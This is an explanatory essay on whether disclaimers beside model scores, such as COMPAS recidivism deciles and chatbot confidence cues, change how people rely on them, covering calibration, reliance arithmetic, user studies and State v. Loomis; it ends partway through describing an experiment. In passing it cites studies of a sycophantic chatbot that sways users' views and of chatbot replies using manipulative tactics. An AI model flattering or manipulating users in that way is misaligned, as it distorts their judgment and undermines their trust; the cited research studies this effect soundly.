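# Do disclaimers about what a model's score means change how people use it?

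## What a score is, and what a disclaimer says about it

A score is a number, rank or category that a model gives to a person, a case or an answer. Judges see scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending, lenders see credit ratings, doctors see estimates of a patient's chance of disease, and some chatbots attach a confidence figure to what they write. Many of these scores come with a disclaimer, a statement on or near the score that explains what it does not show or what people should not use it for. Typical examples are "indicative only", "not a diagnosis" and "based on group data". Companies, courts and lawmakers rely on disclaimers as a safeguard against misuse. Researchers have tested whether disclaimers change what users believe, what they decide and how good their decisions are. The results of these tests are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how a model produces a score.

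### How a model produces a score

Developers usually build a score from past cases. They record the initial facts of each case and what happened later. A statistical procedure finds the combination of initial facts that best predicts the outcome, and the resulting formula turns the facts of a new case into a number.

One example is COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that the American company Northpointe first developed in 1998. Courts, jails and probation offices use it to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, but government evaluators have described much of it. In *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, Lansing (2012) listed six inputs to the state's recidivism scale: three sub-scores (criminal involvement, problems with school and work, substance abuse), the person's age at first arrest, their current age,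 and their prior arrests per year since the first. A logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, gives each input a weight.

In New York, the yes-or-no outcome is a new arrest, for a felony or practically any misdemeanour, within two years of the start of probation. A judge presumably wants to know whether the person will commit a crime, but police never solve many offences, and they arrest some people who did nothing. Where they patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, equal conduct leads to unequal arrest records. The data also have gaps. Lansing could not subtract the time people spent in jail during the two years, when they had little chance of a new arrest. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), on a COMPAS scale for defendants awaiting trial, includes a caution that the underlying data could miss felonies outside one Michigan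 county.

Chatbot confidence has a similar gap. A language model gives each word or word fragment a probability of coming next in the text, which is different from the probability that a claim is true. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, an experiment on how people use chatbot advice, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) coloured red the fragments to which GPT-4o had given a probability below about 37% (a log probability of −1). Participants learned only that red meant "uncertain". But a model can split its probability between "around" and "roughly", which mean the same thing, while giving a wrong total a probability close to 100%.

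### Why a 7 is not a 70% chance

Users of COMPAS see a decile from 1 to 10, not the raw result of the equation. Northpointe explained the conversion in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The company sorts the raw scores of a norm group, a comparison set of offenders, from lowest to highest and cuts the list into ten roughly equal parts. In the composite norm group of 7,381 people, raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87, and anyone who scores between about 0.0 and 0.2 gets a 7. A decile of 7 therefore means that roughly 60% of the comparison group scored lower and roughly 30% scored higher. Northpointe told users that deciles "can only be interpreted in a relative sense".

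Finding out how often people with a 7 are rearrested requires following them over time. Lansing followed 16,303 New York probationers who started supervision in 2009. Within two years, police had rearrested 9.1% of those with a decile score of 1. The share rose with each decile, to 22.8% at 4, 36.4% at 7 and 64.1% at 10.

The figure for a 7 is about half the 70% that a careless reader would infer from the score. It is also barely above the 34.0% for everyone in the study, so a probationer who scores 7 out of ten is almost average, even though the score looks bad. A 7 is four times as risky as a 1, not seven times.

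Even the 36.4% does not hold for other groups. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* covers people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2009 and released from jail before trial. Police rearrested 38.4% of those in the medium band (deciles 5 to 7) within twelve months, compared with 32.7% of New York's medium band after two years. In Broward's medium band, the rate was 42.2% for men and 19.6% for women, though the women's figure is rough because they made up only 14% of the sample. The low band held 56.8% of the Broward group, but would have held 40% if the group had resembled the norm group.

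Someone also chooses the norm group that people are compared with. In a draft called *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, Wisconsin's corrections department set out to choose one for its future assessments. A different choice would change some people's deciles even if the people themselves stayed the same.

The labels on a score report can make a rank sound like a probability. Northpointe's sample report, *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, labels the deciles for recidivism and violence "Low", "Medium" and "High", but labels those for needs such as substance abuse "Unlikely", "Probable" and "Highly Probable". Under the guide's cut-points, a 5 is "Medium" for recidivism and "Highly Probable" for substance abuse, though both scores are ranks.

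### Four kinds of disclaimer

The statements that people attach to scores do different jobs, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

An accuracy warning is a statement that the score or advice may be wrong, with or without an error rate. Bo and colleagues placed one under chatbot advice: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". This warning does not indicate how often the advice is wrong.

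In a meaning statement, the author explains what the score measures. Lansing wrote one for New York's scale, saying that it estimates a general risk of rearrest and "not the risk of rearrest for specific types of offenses". The reason was that people on probation for traffic-law convictions, mostly drink-driving, had a rearrest rate of 15.9%, compared with 40.9% for people convicted under the ordinary criminal code, and the scale substantially overestimated the risk for some of the drivers.

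A use restriction names decisions that a score may not determine. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may not use COMPAS scores "to determine whether an offender is incarcerated". It also ordered written warnings on reports that contain the scores.

The last type of disclaimer is the status notice, which states what kind of thing the output is, as in "not medical advice". Northpointe's guide describes its basic scales, such as financial problems, as "not meant to be predictive". Yet a table in the same guide shows that each extra decile on the financial-problems scale goes with a 5% higher rate of return to prison for breaking parole rules, in a sample of 6,485 people leaving Californian prisons. The notice records what the maker intends, but the scale can still predict, so a probation officer who notices the pattern has some grounds for ignoring the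 notice.

The kind of disclaimer a user needs depends on the mistake. A judge who reads a 7 as a 70% chance has misread a score that may be working as designed. Warning the judge that the score could be wrong helps little, because the warning doesn't show whether the true figure is 90% or 40%. Only a statement of what the score means corrects the misreading. Under a use restriction, the judge can go on believing the 70% figure as long as the sentence is based on something else.

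### Stated limits as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many tools for scoring people, to supply instructions for use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these instructions must cover the system's "capabilities and limitations of performance", including its tested level of accuracy, foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and, where applicable, information that helps in interpreting the output. The instructions go to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The article does not require the limits to appear beside each score.

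The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement fall under the earlier date and medical devices under the later. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

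### Five stages between a disclaimer and a better decision

The stated purpose of Article 13 is to let deployers interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. For a disclaimer to serve that purpose, the user has to notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it, and the action has to improve the decision.

A disclaimer under a score of 7 might read "this score ranks people against a comparison group", and judges may respond to it differently. A judge with forty files may never read it. Repetition makes that more likely. Bo and colleagues point to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore an unfounded warning they see repeatedly. Another judge reads the line but still estimates a 70% risk, not realising that "ranks" corrects that reading. A third understands it but doubts that it matters for this defendant. A fourth lowers the estimate from 70% to 40% but still detains the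 defendant, because this judge's decision threshold, the estimated risk above which a person acts, is 30%. A fifth releases someone they would otherwise have detained. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the person then does and on how the judge weighs a new offence against weeks in jail for someone harmless.

Researchers often measure only one of these stages. A recall question measures noticing, a quiz measures understanding, and a trust rating measures something close to belief. Success at an early stage is weak evidence of success at later ones, since each judge in the example got further than the one before and only the last changed the decision. Failure at an early stage is more informative, because a disclaimer that nobody read can hardly have improved anything. If researchers measure only the final stage and find no effect, they can't tell which stage failed.

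### Reliance and calibration

Researchers use three terms to describe the last two stages. Over-reliance is following a score or advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is avoiding both errors.

Bo and colleagues measured these in two steps. Each participant answered a question alone, then saw the chatbot's advice, then answered again. The analysis keeps only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply agreed with it. Among cases where the advice was better than the person's own answer, the share who switched to it is the rate of correct reliance on the model. Among cases where the advice was no better, the share who kept their own answer is the rate of correct self-reliance. The measure that combines them is

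appropriate reliance ratio = (share who follow good advice) ÷ (share who follow bad advice).

If 60% of people take good advice and 30% take bad advice, the ratio of the two shares is 2. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. If a disclaimer cut the shares to 30% and 10%, the ratio would rise to 3 even though 70% of people would now reject good advice, so it is safer to read the two shares separately.

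For numerical answers, reliance can be measured by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice as a share of the distance available. Someone who guesses 400, hears 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of 0.5. Researchers choose how much movement counts as reliance, and their choice affects the rate they report. In the same experiment, participants who estimated the number of beans in a jar relied on the chatbot in 79.7% of trials if any real movement counted, in 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and in 32.7% if they had to move almost all the way to its figure.

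All this assumes that the advice is either right or wrong, which suits a multiple-choice question but suits a risk score badly. If a tool puts a defendant in a group with a 36% rearrest rate, neither a new arrest nor a clean record shows that the score was wrong. Many cases are needed to check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual frequency. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them should be right.

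Lansing checked calibration by comparing expected and actual rearrest rates in each decile, and found them close. But the scale somewhat underestimated rearrest for people aged 16 to 18 and substantially overestimated it from the mid-forties on. A score can therefore be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for people of a particular defendant's age, and a disclaimer that gives a single error rate would hide that. People's confidence can also be well or poorly calibrated. Bo and colleagues asked participants how confident they were before and after receiving advice, reasoning that people should be less confident when they are about to make the wrong choice.

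### How large an effect is, and what a null result means

Experimenters often report the effect of a disclaimer as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Suppose people who see a score put a defendant's chance of reoffending at 60 on average, those who also see a disclaimer put it at 55, and answers in each group have a standard deviation of 20. Then d is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that about 60% of the disclaimer group fall below the average of the other group, compared with 50% if the disclaimer had no effect. Whether that shift matters depends on how many people's estimates are close to the threshold at which they would change their decision.

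Researchers call a result "significant" when chance alone would seldom produce a difference so large. A result that is not significant could be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the disclaimer had no effect. With 50 people in each group, an observed d of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.64, so the data are consistent with a slight backfire, no effect, or an effect larger than medium. With 1,000 people in each group and an observed d of 0.02, the interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.11. Neither result is significant, but the second is real evidence that the effect is close to zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.2, an experimenter needs roughly 390 people in each group.

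Bo and colleagues planned for about 100 people per group, each answering two questions of each type, which they judged enough to detect a difference of 0.4 in the appropriate reliance ratio. On law-school reasoning questions, two of their techniques, coloured highlighting and advice that did not name the answer, produced higher ratios than plain advice, but the difference was "not significant at our power level". A study of that size could easily miss an improvement of 0.2.

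## What a disclaimer could change, in theory

How much a disclaimer can improve decisions depends mostly on how good the advice is when the user would have decided differently without that advice. Simple arithmetic shows this, and also shows that general warnings can help less than one might expect.

### When caution helps

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether police will rearrest someone within two years, and look only at the cases where the user's own answer and the advice differ. One of the two must be right. Let p be the share of these cases in which the advice is right, and f the share in which the user gives way and follows it. Suppose for now that the user cannot tell good advice from bad, and so follows both equally often. Then

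share of correct decisions = fp + (1 − f)(1 − p).

Here fp is the right advice that the user followed, and (1 − f)(1 − p) is the wrong advice that the user rejected.

Suppose there are 100 such cases, the advice is right in 60 of them, and the user follows it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. The user gets 56 cases right, 48 by following right advice and 8 by rejecting wrong advice. If a warning lowers the follow rate to 60%, the user gets 36 + 16 = 52 right, four fewer than before. If the advice were right in only 30 cases, the same drop would raise the number of correct decisions from 38 to 46. In general, following the advice less often helps only if the advice is right less than half the time.

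When the user and the model are both right or both wrong, their accuracy changes equally, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. The model is therefore right in fewer than half of the disagreements exactly when it is less accurate than the user. A general warning helps people who are more accurate than the model and harms people who are less accurate, even though the warning is equally true for both.

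The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often one kind is worse. Suppose a doctor thinks that following wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Caution then reduces expected harm whenever p is below 0.75. In general, if following wrong advice is k times as harmful, the cut-off is k ÷ (1 + k). This is probably the strongest argument for a blanket warning on a fairly accurate tool, but it requires someone to have decided which mistake is worse.

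### Telling right advice from wrong

Now suppose the user can sometimes tell right advice from wrong, and follows 80% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice. With p at 0.6, the user gets 72 of 100 cases right, 48 by following right advice and 24 by rejecting wrong advice. This user follows the advice in 64 cases, and someone who followed it in 64 cases chosen at random would get about 53 right. The 19 extra correct decisions come from the 40-point gap between the two rates (the gain is 2p(1 − p) times the gap, or 0.48 × 0.4).

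*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, treats this feel for quality as the core of appropriate reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits a user's losses into two parts, one from relying too much or too little overall and the other from failing to see when the AI is the better guide. It separates them using the best score anyone could reach while following the advice as often as the user did. In the example, a perfectly informed person who followed the advice 64 times would follow all 60 pieces of right advice and 4 wrong ones, for a score of 96. So of the user's 28 mistakes, 4 come from following the advice too often and 24 from misjudging when to follow it.

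A general warning is worded the same beside right and wrong advice, so it can't show which advice is right. To tell them apart, users need information that varies from case to case, such as a confidence figure for the particular answer, a source to look up, or a note that the tool had no out-of-state arrest records for this defendant.

A general warning can still help in two ways. First, it can help someone who has some feel for quality but is far too trusting, because they will mostly become more cautious about advice they already doubted. Suppose such a person follows 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, and a warning lowers those rates to 87% and 50%. If 60% of the advice is right, their correct decisions rise from 69% to 72%. At that level of accuracy, a warning helps only if it reduces the following of wrong advice by more than one and a half times as many percentage points as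 the following of right advice. Second, a warning such as "Remember to verify this" may lead a user to look something up, and what they find will differ from case to case. This only works if the user has the time and means to check, and a judge, for example, can't look up whether a defendant will be rearrested.

Real users seem to be less trusting than the person in these examples. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People disagreed with it in about a third of cases, and it was right in about 62% of those. They adopted only 34% of the right advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice.

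With those figures, the formula gives about 52 correct decisions per 100 disagreements. If a warning halved both rates of following, the number would drop to about 45. Always following the AI would give 62. In these pooled data, a blanket warning with that effect would have led to fewer correct decisions, though we can infer little about any one clinic or court from such a mixed pool.

The same team also used the data to test having a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, decide the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. This 18-point gap is only slightly larger than the 14-point gap for people who saw the advice. Most of the improvement came from following the AI more often, whereas an accuracy warning is meant to make people follow it less.

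Case-specific information is harder to supply than a general warning because the provider needs some way of knowing which outputs are doubtful. This may be one reason general warnings are so common. When Bo and colleagues tested a general reminder and two other techniques on chatbot advice, the techniques mostly reduced over-reliance while also reducing useful reliance.

### Beliefs can move while decisions stay put

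A warning can change a judge's estimate of risk without changing the decision, because the estimate is a percentage but the decision is yes or no. Suppose a judge rates eight defendants at 12, 22, 32, 42, 52, 62, 72 and 82%, and detains anyone above 40%. A warning then lowers every rating by 5 points. All eight estimates change, but the only decision that changes is for the defendant who drops from 42 to 37%, so the judge detains four people instead of five.

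The effect on decisions depends on how many defendants have ratings just above the threshold. If ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a 5-point shift changes 5% of decisions. If most ratings fall between 40 and 45, it changes most decisions. If none do, it changes none, and an experimenter would find that the warning changed beliefs but not decisions.

Effects on decisions are also harder to detect. With evenly spread ratings and one rating per person, an experimenter needs about 520 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point shift in belief, and about 1,530 for the same chance of detecting the matching fall in detentions, from 60% to 55%. A study that measures both can easily find a significant effect on beliefs and a non-significant one on decisions, even when both are real.

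A disclaimer that shifts a judge's risk ratings slightly would mostly change the closest calls. If a judge detains people whose risk is above 40%, then by that judge's own standards it matters little whether someone rated at 42% is detained. Changing a decision the judge feels strongly about would take a much larger shift, which might be a mistake if the score was roughly right.

A use restriction may change a judge's decisions without changing the judge's beliefs. An experimenter who only asked about beliefs would miss that effect.

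### Why users might not respond

The arithmetic explains why a disclaimer that changes beliefs may not improve decisions, but it doesn't explain why some disclaimers change nothing at all. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several testable explanations for that.

Anchoring may limit what a disclaimer can change. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although they could see that the number came from a wheel and had no reason to rely on it. If risk scores work the same way, even a disclaimer that users read, understand and believe will do little, because the score will already have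 influenced them.

An experiment could test this by varying the score and the disclaimer separately. One group would see a defendant with a score of 8, another would see the same defendant with a 2, and half of each group would also see the disclaimer. If people anchor on the score, the difference between the two groups' judgments should be about as large with the disclaimer as without it. If the disclaimer removes most of the difference, anchoring isn't what stops disclaimers from working. A difference doesn't by itself show anchoring, because a risk score carries real information and a sensible person should move towards it somewhat. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI advice, found that people who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it (correlations of 0.30 to 0.43). Anchoring would produce that pattern, but so would averaging one's own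 view with the advice.

The idea of habituation, or alarm fatigue, comes largely from research on computer security. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on an interface that points out manipulative tactics in chatbot replies, cites one of the standard works, *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues. According to *Safety Nudges* (2026), on real-time warnings for chatbot users, people pay less attention to security warnings and comply with them less as the warnings are repeated. If the same holds for scores, a disclaimer will have some effect the first time, less by the twentieth, and more again if someone changes its wording or appearance. Habituation can't explain why a disclaimer fails the first time someone sees it. Most experiments show people a handful of cases in one sitting, so they can test whether a disclaimer works when it is new but reveal little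 about its effect on a judge in the third year of using a tool.

Some evidence suggests that attention isn't the whole problem. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people worked with AI-written paragraphs expressing their political opinions. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between versions. Some of the pop-ups described specific distortions, such as making the writer's opinion seem more extreme. Without a disclaimer, 23.1% of writers edited the AI's text and 57.8% strictly preferred it to their own. None of the disclaimers reliably changed either figure. Clicking a button is weak evidence that someone read the disclaimer, but habituation is an unlikely explanation because people had to dismiss the pop-up only twice in one session.

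Users might also read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. People who admit their limits can seem more trustworthy, and so might a tool that displays "this may be inaccurate". The evidence for this is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in one of three positions or no disclaimer. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. Todkar bases the "transparency paradox" mainly on remarks like this. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them.

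People who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one. The ratings therefore mostly reflect something other than the disclaimer.

The honesty explanation predicts that trust will be higher among people randomly assigned to see the disclaimer than among those who are not. Equal or lower trust would count against this explanation. In at least one large experiment, explicit warnings about a flattering chatbot lowered trust in it but left its effect on people's views largely intact (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*).

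Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may think a warning applies to others. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), W. Phillips Davison described the general pattern as people's tendency to think a persuasive message affects others more than it affects them. A user could accept that "people tend to rely too much on this tool" and see no reason to rely on it less. Similarly, a judge might accept that the tool is often wrong but feel sure that it is right about this defendant.

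If this is the reason, warnings should work better when they are personal, for instance when they show users how often they have followed wrong advice. People who think they are less open to influence than others should also respond least to general warnings. It would count against this explanation if people readily admitted that the advice had swayed them and were swayed anyway. Something like this happened in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, where participants easily noticed that the AI had tailored its advice to their situation (d = 1.46, a very large effect) and said that it had influenced them more, but still moved further towards the advice. They weren't reading a disclaimer, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that knowing one is open to influence gives little protection.

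The remaining explanation applies when only some items carry a label. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) argued that if fact-checkers mark some false headlines, readers will take the unmarked ones to have passed the check. It used a simple model to show that a rational reader would do this. Suppose half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine half of the headlines without error and mark the false ones they find. The unmarked headlines are then all of the true ones and half of the false ones, so two in three are true, and the reader should raise their belief in an unmarked headline from 50% to 67%.

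In the first experiment, with 5,271 people, a "disputed" tag lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised the rating of untagged false headlines in the same group to 0.229. Both effects were small, and the first was three to four times as large as the second. The second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a blunter "FALSE" stamp and found bigger effects. The stamp lowered the share of false headlines that people would consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%, but raised it to 36.2% for false headlines left unstamped.

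Pennycook and colleagues also ran a test that could have disproved their explanation. If readers trust unmarked headlines because they think someone has checked them, stamping the verified ones "TRUE" should remove the effect, since readers can then tell that unmarked headlines are unchecked. The stamp did remove the effect, and even reversed it slightly. None of the other explanations has been tested this directly.

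Some of the extra trust was reasonable. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with 16 of 32 headlines in the group that saw no stamps. Selective labels give information about specific cases, so they should raise trust in the items they leave unmarked. Users go wrong when they overestimate how much checking a missing label implies, or misread what the label is about.

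Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found signs of such a misreading. They showed 1,354 people news posts with images, some made by AI and some by humans, and some groups saw an "AI-generated" label on the AI images. The label describes how the image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true, but people treated it as a verdict on the claim. Those who saw labels were somewhat better at spotting false claims beside AI images (84.9% correct, against 82.1% without labels), but they doubted more of the true claims beside AI images and believed more of the false claims beside human-made ones. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d = 0.05). Belief in true claims beside human-made images did not rise, although this misreading would predict that it would.

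This problem can arise when a tool flags only its uncertain scores, or when a court report has warnings for one scale and none for the next. It can't arise within a single tool that puts the same disclaimer under every score.

### Protection for the issuer

All these explanations assume that the disclaimer is meant to influence the user. Another view is that its main purpose is to protect whoever issued it. If a patient follows a wrong score and comes to harm, the company can point to the line that read "not a diagnosis". On this view the issuer benefits whether or not anyone reads the disclaimer, so it has little reason to find out whether the disclaimer changes what users do.

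The view that disclaimers serve only to protect their issuers would explain some of their familiar features, such as identical wording on every output and small type at the bottom of the screen. Experiments on users can't refute this view, because it is compatible with any result about users, but evidence about issuers could. For example, a company that tests its disclaimers on users and rewrites the ones that fail is doing more than protecting itself.

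Disclaimers may also protect issuers less than the explanation assumes. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) concludes that ChatGPT's warning that it may produce inaccurate information probably would not shield its maker under American law, except in very specific circumstances. In a defamation case, the warning would matter only if it led the user to understand that the output was untrue, because a user who doesn't believe a false accusation doesn't think less of its victim. Henderson and colleagues expect many users to dismiss the warning as boilerplate, in which case it gives the company little protection. They also point out that OpenAI was advertising the product as a source of "Instant Answers" at the time, which weakens the warning.

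Defamation is a special case because the harm depends on what the reader believes, so the company's protection depends on the warning working. A lender's or hospital's liability for a bad score could depend on other questions, such as whether it took reasonable care, and there a disclaimer that nobody reads might still offer some protection. An issuer may also add a disclaimer simply because its lawyers think it could help and it costs almost nothing.

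A warning that works can shift legal risk to the user. Henderson and colleagues note that someone who understands that a chatbot's claims may be false, and then repeats one about a real person, may be more liable for it because they had notice.

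## Experiments on warnings required by law

Most issuers write their own disclaimers, but when a court or lawmaker dictates the text, researchers can test the exact words that users see. They have done this with the warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered in 2016 for COMPAS scores.

### The case of Eric Loomis

In early 2013, Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five crimes related to a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the state's corrections department prepared a presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender, and attached a COMPAS risk assessment. It scored his risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Loomis scored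 high on all three.

In the report, the department had already told readers not to use the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to treat the scores as factors in the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment tools. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

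Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check COMPAS's accuracy because its formula is a trade secret, that a sentence drawing on its scores is not individual because they describe groups, and that the tool takes gender into account. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments, provided that judges observe certain limits. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge who considers a score must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must carry a written notice that lists these limits and five cautions.

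The court upheld the sentence. At a hearing after the sentencing, the trial judge had said the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". That may be right, but the judge said this after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody can check what the judge would have done without seeing the score. Still, a use restriction in the same report did not stop the judge from naming the score as a reason for prison.

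Part of the difficulty is that the court limited how much weight a score may have but still let judges use it. Judges may treat a score as relevant to whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. If they decide the offender can't, the likely result is prison, even though the score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, though judges can tell which they are doing only by introspection.

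A higher court can check whether a judge has met the duty to give other reasons, but it could not reverse a sentence because the judge had read a caution and then forgotten it. *State v. Bolstad* (2021) gives an idea of how such a check works. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) recounts that Wisconsin's Court of Appeals reversed the sentence because the trial judge had not stated the grounds for it.

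But judges can easily meet this duty, because nearly every offender facing prison has a serious charge or a criminal record. Loomis's judge could cite both. Much of the information used to calculate the score also comes from the offender's record. The COMPAS report on Loomis listed 21 questions and answers, including how often police had arrested him (12 times) and how often he had gone back into custody while on parole (five or more). A judge who cites "his history" as an independent reason alongside the score is partly counting the same facts twice.

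### What a judge can learn from the five cautions

The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. To decide that, a judge would need to know whether the score is likely to be too high or too low, and by how much. The table groups the cautions by kind and shows in which direction, if any, a judge could adjust the score based on each.

| Caution, in brief | Kind | Direction |
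|---|---|---|
| Northpointe keeps secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores | Accuracy warning | None |
| Scores rest on group data and identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals | Meaning statement | None |
| Some studies have raised questions about whether scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk | Accuracy warning | Down, for minority offenders |
| The tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin | Accuracy warning | None |
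| Northpointe developed the tool for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | Status notice | None |

None of the five warnings quantifies the problem it describes. For example, a defendant has good reason to complain that a formula is secret, but its secrecy doesn't show whether it is accurate.

The caution about group data comes closest to correcting the mistake of reading a 7 as a 70% chance. A judge who understands it will know that the score describes people like Loomis, but not how many of those people reoffend. Lansing found that in New York, 36.4% of people with a decile score of 7 did. Without such a figure, the judge has been told to drop the 70% reading but has nothing to replace it with. The caution also applies to the judge's own hunches, which are based on earlier defendants, so it gives little reason to prefer them to the score.

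A judge can't tell from the caution about a national sample whether police rearrest Wisconsin offenders more or less often than the comparison group. The court hoped the caution would be temporary, and said that once someone had validated the tool in Wisconsin, the notice should drop it or explain the results. A local rearrest rate for each score would be far more useful to a judge than this caution.

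Only the caution about minority offenders implies a direction, and even that is uncertain. The opinion mentions an analysis of Broward County data which found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as higher risk than white ones. Northpointe disputes this, and the dispute is partly about what counts as unfair. Suppose that in every ethnic group, police later rearrest 60% of the people a tool labels "high risk" and 20% of those it labels "low risk". The labels then mean the same for everybody. If half of a group has the high label, 60 in every 100 people are never rearrested, and 20 of those 60 (33%) had the high label. If only a fifth of a group has it, the figure is 8 out of 72 (11%).

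The first group has three times the rate of false alarms, although the labels are equally accurate for both groups. A judge who lowered the first group's scores would underestimate how often police rearrest its members. But if police arrest people in that group more readily for the same conduct, lowering the scores would make them reflect more accurately how often its members commit crimes. A judge can't tell from the caution whether police do this.

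A judge can, however, obey the restrictions in the same notice, such as "do not use this to set the length of the sentence", without adjusting any number.

### Why critics expected the cautions to fail

The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2017 comment on *State v. Loomis* gave three reasons for predicting that the notice would not make judges sceptical in any useful way.

The cautions don't show how strong the criticisms are. The notice mentions "questions" about minority offenders but doesn't name the studies or report their findings, and critics have said much harsher things. The comment also raises the opposite worry, that judges might discount the scores too much and fail to identify low-risk offenders. A judge who doesn't know how serious the flaws are can't tell how much to discount the scores.

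The comment also argues that judges can't evaluate the tool because they don't know how it weighs its inputs and had few studies to consult. Even the Wisconsin Supreme Court struggled to understand it. Justice Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had received few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief. If seven justices couldn't understand the tool after full briefing and oral argument, a trial judge with a one-page notice is unlikely to do better.

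The third reason is that judges are under pressure to use risk assessments. Academics, senior judges and the drafters of the Model Penal Code had all endorsed their use at sentencing, and some states require it. A judge who reads five cautions about a tool that the legal system encourages may well conclude that it can't be that bad. According to the comment, people also tend to give more weight to numbers that seem expert than to other evidence, and to anchor on them.

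*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a broader criticism of *State v. Loomis*, which relies on judges' discretion as the remedy. It argues that the court was right to see the dangers of COMPAS, but that calling on judges to override bad scores eased the court's worries without reducing the harm.

These were predictions. The comment cites research on anchoring and on how people treat algorithms, but it cites no test of the cautions, and the court had not tested them either.

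### Testing one of the cautions

Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) tested the caution about minority offenders in *The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgment*. They showed 225 American crowdworkers descriptions of the same 40 people arrested in Broward County. A third saw only the descriptions, a third also saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with the caution beneath it. Participants predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years, and earned a bonus if they got more than 65% right.

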